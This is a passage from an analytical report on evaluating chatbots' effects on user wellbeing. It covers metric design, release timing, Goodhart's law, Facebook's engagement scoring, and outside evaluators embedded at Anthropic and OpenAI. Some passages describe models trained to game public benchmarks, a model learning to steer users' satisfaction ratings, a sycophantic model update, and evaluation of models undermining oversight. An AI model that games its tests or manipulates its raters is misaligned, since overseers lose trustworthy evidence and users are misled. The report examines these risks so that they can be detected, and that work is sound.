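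### Return on flourishing

A 2026 proposal combines a full weighing with several limits. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, define the "return on flourishing" as

RoF = ΔF / C

Here ΔF is the change in flourishing that a project causes, and C is the resources it uses. They divide flourishing into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing, and combine surveys with records such as sickness absence. They would use the ratio alongside financial appraisal and safety tests, and don't think it is ready to serve as an AI system's reward.

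A company should normally approve or expand an AI project only if it meets five conditions. The overall return has to be positive compared with what would have happened otherwise. No important dimension may fall below a threshold agreed beforehand, and no substantially affected group may suffer an unacceptable loss. The result has to hold under other reasonable weights, measures and time periods, and the project has to do at least as well as other feasible designs. The company should not set the weights and thresholds alone.

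Ruan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company that introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs, one business unit after another over 12 months. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers have less autonomy, feel less financially secure and find less meaning in their work. In an ordinary business case, this would count as a success. Under the five conditions, the company would have to redesign the project, for example by guaranteeing retraining or sharing the gains through better pay, and test it again.

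The conditions are more useful than the ratio. Under them, a large total benefit can't make up for an unacceptable loss to one group, such as the 100,000 people in the earlier example who lost a full point of satisfaction. The condition about other designs is particularly useful for AI, since developers can often choose between several versions of a feature.

The ratio is awkward for a release decision. By the time a model is ready, the developer has spent most of the money. HM Treasury tells analysts to ignore unrecoverable costs because they shouldn't affect what to do next. If training cost $1 billion and the launch will cost $10 million, leaving out the training cost makes the return about 100 times as high. Ratios also favour small projects. A release that produces 10,000 units of flourishing for $1 million has twice the return of one that produces a million units for $200 million, but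 it does only a hundredth of the good.

The limits create a statistical problem too. With six dimensions and five groups of users, a developer would make 30 comparisons. If each has a 2.5% chance of showing statistically significant harm by chance and the comparisons are independent, a harmless model has a 53% chance of failing at least one. The developer could demand stronger evidence for each comparison, but would then miss more real harms. Choosing a few dimensions and groups in advance would work better.

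Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the proposal in a field trial, and they want companies to run pilots before using it for high-stakes decisions. A single companion feature would be easier to test first than a whole model.

### When the next model arrives before the results

A trial of skills or friendships might take a school term or a year, but OpenAI moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 in about two months, so the results will often describe a model that few people still use. Governments have a related problem with national indicators. According to the United Nations, George Gray Molina of its development agency said at a UN event in July that some measures change from day to day while others take decades to change, and that nobody has worked out how to build policy around both.

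One remedy is to judge features or product lines instead of individual models. Memory, voice and companion modes often last through several generations, so a year-long trial of memory could still be useful when it ends. The developer would also learn what to change. But features can interact, as the changes in OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update did. A trial of the whole product line, with a group that stays on an older version, would be more likely to detect these interactions.

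Developers could also carry evidence forward from one model to the next, with less confidence each time. Suppose a trial of the first model finds an effect of −0.01 SD with a standard error of 0.005. Later models probably have similar effects, but each replacement might shift the effect up or down by about 0.01 SD. After *k* replacements, the lower end of the 95% interval is

−0.01 − 1.96 × √(0.005² + k × 0.01²)

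This figure is about −0.032 after one replacement and −0.045 after three, so those models would pass a limit of −0.05 without a new trial. After four replacements it is −0.0504, which falls below the limit, so the developer has to run a new trial. At six releases a year, the evidence would last about eight months.

The figure of 0.01 SD for each replacement is invented, and a developer could learn the real one only by repeating its trials. An average would also be a poor guide to an unusual update. Tests of sycophancy and dependence are fast enough to identify such updates, and if a new model behaves very differently in either, the old evidence should lapse at once.

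A third remedy is to agree on results that would trigger the model's withdrawal, then release it. This is easy if the developer keeps the previous model available, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The triggers have to account for repeated checks. If a developer checks every month and each check has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless model has about a 26% chance of causing at least one within a year. Requiring stronger evidence at each check would lower that chance.

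Withdrawal can also do harm. Ruan and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who depend heavily on a companion chatbot may experience even an update as a trauma, much like losing someone they love. A developer that withdraws a companion feature should probably give notice and phase it out, unless the danger is urgent. Withdrawal also doesn't reverse every harm. For example, a student who hasn't learned to write will still need time to learn after the tool is gone.

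Waiting for better evidence also delays the benefits of a new model. If the model is worth $3 a month more than the old one to each of 10 million users, a three-month delay costs them $90 million in total (about £68 million). Some losses could be much larger, for instance if the new model is better at recognizing when a user needs urgent medical care.

The developer can compare that cost with the harm a delay might prevent. Suppose there is some chance that the model lowers life satisfaction by 0.02 points in a way that users don't foresee, so that the loss isn't already part of the $3. At £17,000 per WELLBY, the loss is worth about £28 a month for each user, and the benefit about £2.30. If *p* is the chance that the model is harmful, and a delay would reveal this in time, waiting breaks even when

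28 × p = 2.30

p ≈ 8%

When the chance of harm is below 8%, it is better to release the model and watch it closely, provided the harm would stop once the developer withdrew the model. A much smaller chance would justify waiting if the harm would last for years after withdrawal.

The £68 million is the value of the benefits lost by holding the model back from everyone, which a trial doesn't require. The developer could launch the model for nearly all users and keep 50,000 randomly chosen people on the old one. Over three months, those people would lose benefits worth about £340,000 in total, and the developer would get the same comparison as in the staged release. This seems the better choice for an ordinary update whose effects are easy to reverse. For a companion mode aimed at teenagers, where the harm could be serious and slow to heal, starting with a small group makes more sense.

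## Keeping the measurements independent and hard to game

If a poor wellbeing score can delay a launch, the developer has a reason to raise the score, which may be easier than making users better off. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers use them for control, and economists now call this Goodhart's law. It can happen without cheating, because a product team working honestly to raise a score can do so in ways that don't help users.

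### Four ways to improve a figure without helping users

A developer can train a model to the test. ImpactBench's transcripts are public, so a developer could train a model to invite users to weigh their options in similar conversations, while it still made users' decisions for them in others. This may already have happened with alignment tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game these benchmarks.

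A higher score on published questions than on new ones of the same kind can be a sign of gaming. Suppose a model passes 90% of 400 published test conversations and 70% of 400 new ones. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 6 points. The new conversations might be harder, but an outsider can check that by trying both sets on a model that came out before the test did.

Choosing a favourable sample or survey date can also make results look better than they are. Suppose 10,000 people start using a chatbot with an average life satisfaction of 7.0. Three months later, the 8,000 who still use it average 7.1, and the 2,000 who stopped average 6.0. A survey of current users would show a gain of 0.1 points, although the average for the whole group fell by 0.12. An outsider should be suspicious if a report doesn't say how many people started, or if the survey moves from exam season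 to the summer holidays without explanation.

Users' answers are also easy to steer, because a chatbot can talk to the people who rate it. The app might ask users how lonely they feel just after a pleasant conversation, or a model trained on ratings might learn to end conversations in a way that improves the next rating. Random assignment doesn't solve this if the new model steers answers and the old one doesn't. One warning sign is users giving more favorable answers in the app than in an independent online survey with the same wording.

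Finally, a company can drop studies whose results it dislikes. In a filing made public in November 2025, American school districts suing Meta, Facebook's owner, allege that it did so with Project Mercury, a 2020 study it ran with the research company Nielsen. According to the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta then ended the project. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. That can be a good reason, but outsiders can't judge it if they don't know the study exists.

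A company can make a harmful product look beneficial by publishing only the studies with favorable results. Suppose a product lowers wellbeing by 0.03 SD and the company runs 20 studies, each with a standard error of 0.05 SD. Five or six will probably show a benefit by chance. If the company publishes only those, the average published benefit will be about 0.03 SD. Outsiders can look for a regular survey that stops appearing, a planned study with no published results, or a long series of small studies with no bad results.

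### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it chose the posts in people's news feeds, citing wellbeing as a reason. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a public post that contact with people we care about can be good for our wellbeing, while passively reading articles or watching videos may not be. Product teams would now aim for "meaningful social interactions", and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The company seemed sincere, since it told investors that month that changes such as showing fewer viral videos had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day.

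Facebook couldn't observe whether an interaction was meaningful, so it awarded points for actions it could count. The Wall Street Journal described the system from internal documents in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the people were. Before that adjustment, a holiday photo with 100 likes and two significant comments would earn 160 points, while a post that started a quarrel and drew 10 likes and 30 significant comments would earn 910.

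Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage because it brought comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the change. Data scientists also warned that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook in 2018 that divisive posts were doing best.

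Facebook staff proposed to stop favouring posts that the company's software predicted people would reshare in long chains. Facebook did this for political and health content in 2020, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg didn't want to extend the change if it would significantly reduce meaningful social interactions. Facebook had started measuring these interactions to improve wellbeing, but the measure had helped to cause the problem and had become a reason not to fix it.

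Facebook replied that people will exploit any ranking system, that it had a team to deal with this, and that political divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021), its vice-president Nick Clegg denied that Facebook systematically ignored inconvenient research.

One experiment supports part of that defence. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random group of Facebook users for three months in 2020. Those users saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, but did not become measurably less polarized. The evidence that the points rewarded bad posts is therefore stronger than the evidence that they divided the country. The original aim was to make users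 feel better, and the points couldn't show whether they did.

### Comparing the safeguards

Registering studies in advance is the best protection against favourable samples and missing studies, as long as the public plan covers the sample and dates as well as the analysis. For example, readers can allow for the change Zhao and colleagues made to their analysis because they can compare it with the plan. A company runs too many A/B tests to register them all, but it could register every study it might use to justify a release. It could still run an unregistered pilot first and register only the studies that looked promising, so outsiders would also need to see a list of its experiments.

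Registration does little to stop a developer from training towards the test, so somebody outside the company has to keep some of the questions secret. Testing a model through the company's API, however, sends every question to the company's own computers. A contract can forbid the company to keep the questions or train on them, but it is safer to use each set once and then publish it. Publication also lets other people check that the questions were fair.

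Measuring an outcome in several ways makes it harder to game. Facebook could have compared its points with a regular survey asking whether people felt their time on the site was worthwhile, and treated a growing gap as a warning. To measure social connection, a developer could combine a question about loneliness, a diary of time spent with friends, and a short survey of those friends. But more measures also make it easier to pick the most flattering one, so the developer should name its main measure in advance.

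Outsiders can check much more if they have usage data, which some AI companies have already shared. For its mental health evaluation, Transluce received anonymized information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. It published a privacy-protecting dataset based on this information, along with a template of the agreements it had signed. However, the data cover only conversations, so they can't be used to tell how the people were doing months later.

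Differential privacy adds random noise to published figures so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. One person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is an adjustable setting. When ε is 0.1, this limit is about 11%, and a common version of the method changes a count by about 10 on average. This hardly matters for a count of 20,000 lonely users, but it could hide a rare and serious harm that affects 15 people. To study such harms, or to link people's chats with their later wellbeing, researchers would have to work with the records of consenting volunteers in a secure room and take out only totals.

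A company can refuse any of these safeguards unless someone has the power to require them. The experiment on reshared posts was part of a large project that Meta ran with university researchers, who registered their analyses and had the final say over the main papers. In *Independence by permission* (2023), Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the research rigorous but did not think it should be a model for future work, because Meta had influenced the agenda and its staff controlled the raw data.

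The EU's Digital Services Act lets regulators require the largest platforms and search engines to share data with approved researchers who study risks to society, but it is unclear how far this covers chatbots. Researchers can also do a lot without a company's permission, such as paying volunteers to stop using AI for a while. But they can't randomly assign people to a model that a company hasn't released.

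### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 both companies began letting outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and the company's own. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams.

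| Evaluator | Subject | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in categories set in advance |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Attacks on models, alignment and safeguards | No agreed standard for reporting when announced |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine oversight | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
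| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI can redact confidential information; the findings are mainly for its own researchers |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing about internal-only models |

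None of these assignments covers users' loneliness, skills or life satisfaction. METR's remit at Anthropic might be broad enough to include them, but its published work there is about risks from the models themselves. Transluce's evaluation of responses to people in crisis comes closest, but it was a separate project and used simulated users.

The access evaluators get also varies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its six weeks of access are not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI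 approves Transluce's staff and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI and can publicly explain the limits of their work. But according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, they can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. In a wellbeing study, this rule could prevent evaluators from reporting an employee's remark that the company had stopped an earlier trial.

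Even so, this kind of access can change a conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But after seeing private data, METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), replied on December 4 that the company could not share the missing material because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's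 work hard for others to verify.

The terms have improved, at least at Anthropic. The company could have vetoed an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it made no redactions. Under the new terms, METR can also say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

Companies should find it easier to publish evidence about users, since learning that a chatbot makes people 0.03 standard deviations lonelier would hardly help a rival build a better model. Anthropic can redact customer data, which is right for individual conversations but would be a poor reason to withhold an average across 50,000 people. Evaluators could list in advance the aggregate figures that the company may not remove.

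Independence is harder to secure than access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers and that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers an earlier exercise with four companies, acknowledges that METR's need for good relations with them shaped the process, which included a "silent exit option". If a company can leave quietly, the public may never learn that an unwelcome study was about to appear.

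Funding is another difficulty. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. If all large developers paid a levy to a public body that chose the evaluators, the evaluators would have much less pressure to please a particular company.

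### The case for letting companies run the studies

The companies have a good case for doing this research themselves. They hold the usage records and have enough users to detect small effects, and only they can give a random group of users a new model early. They can also act quickly on a bad result, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days. Keeping the research in-house means fewer outsiders see private conversations.

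The Facebook documents partly support this case, since the company's own staff identified the problem and proposed remedies. Staff may also have written more frankly because they didn't expect the public to read their memos. A company that has to publish every unwelcome result may choose not to look for such results, so a duty to publish would work only if the company also had a duty to measure a few agreed outcomes.

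But being well placed to run a study doesn't qualify a company to be the only judge of its results. Facebook's researchers had the data and could act quickly, yet they couldn't make the company change a measure that its leaders wanted to protect. When a danger is urgent, a developer should act first and explain afterwards. For a slow effect on friendships or skills, a few weeks of outside checking would be a short delay compared with a trial that has already taken months. The developer could follow a registered plan for the trial, then give an outside team access to the anonymized answers and the code in a secure room. The team would publish its own analysis by a fixed date, whatever the result.
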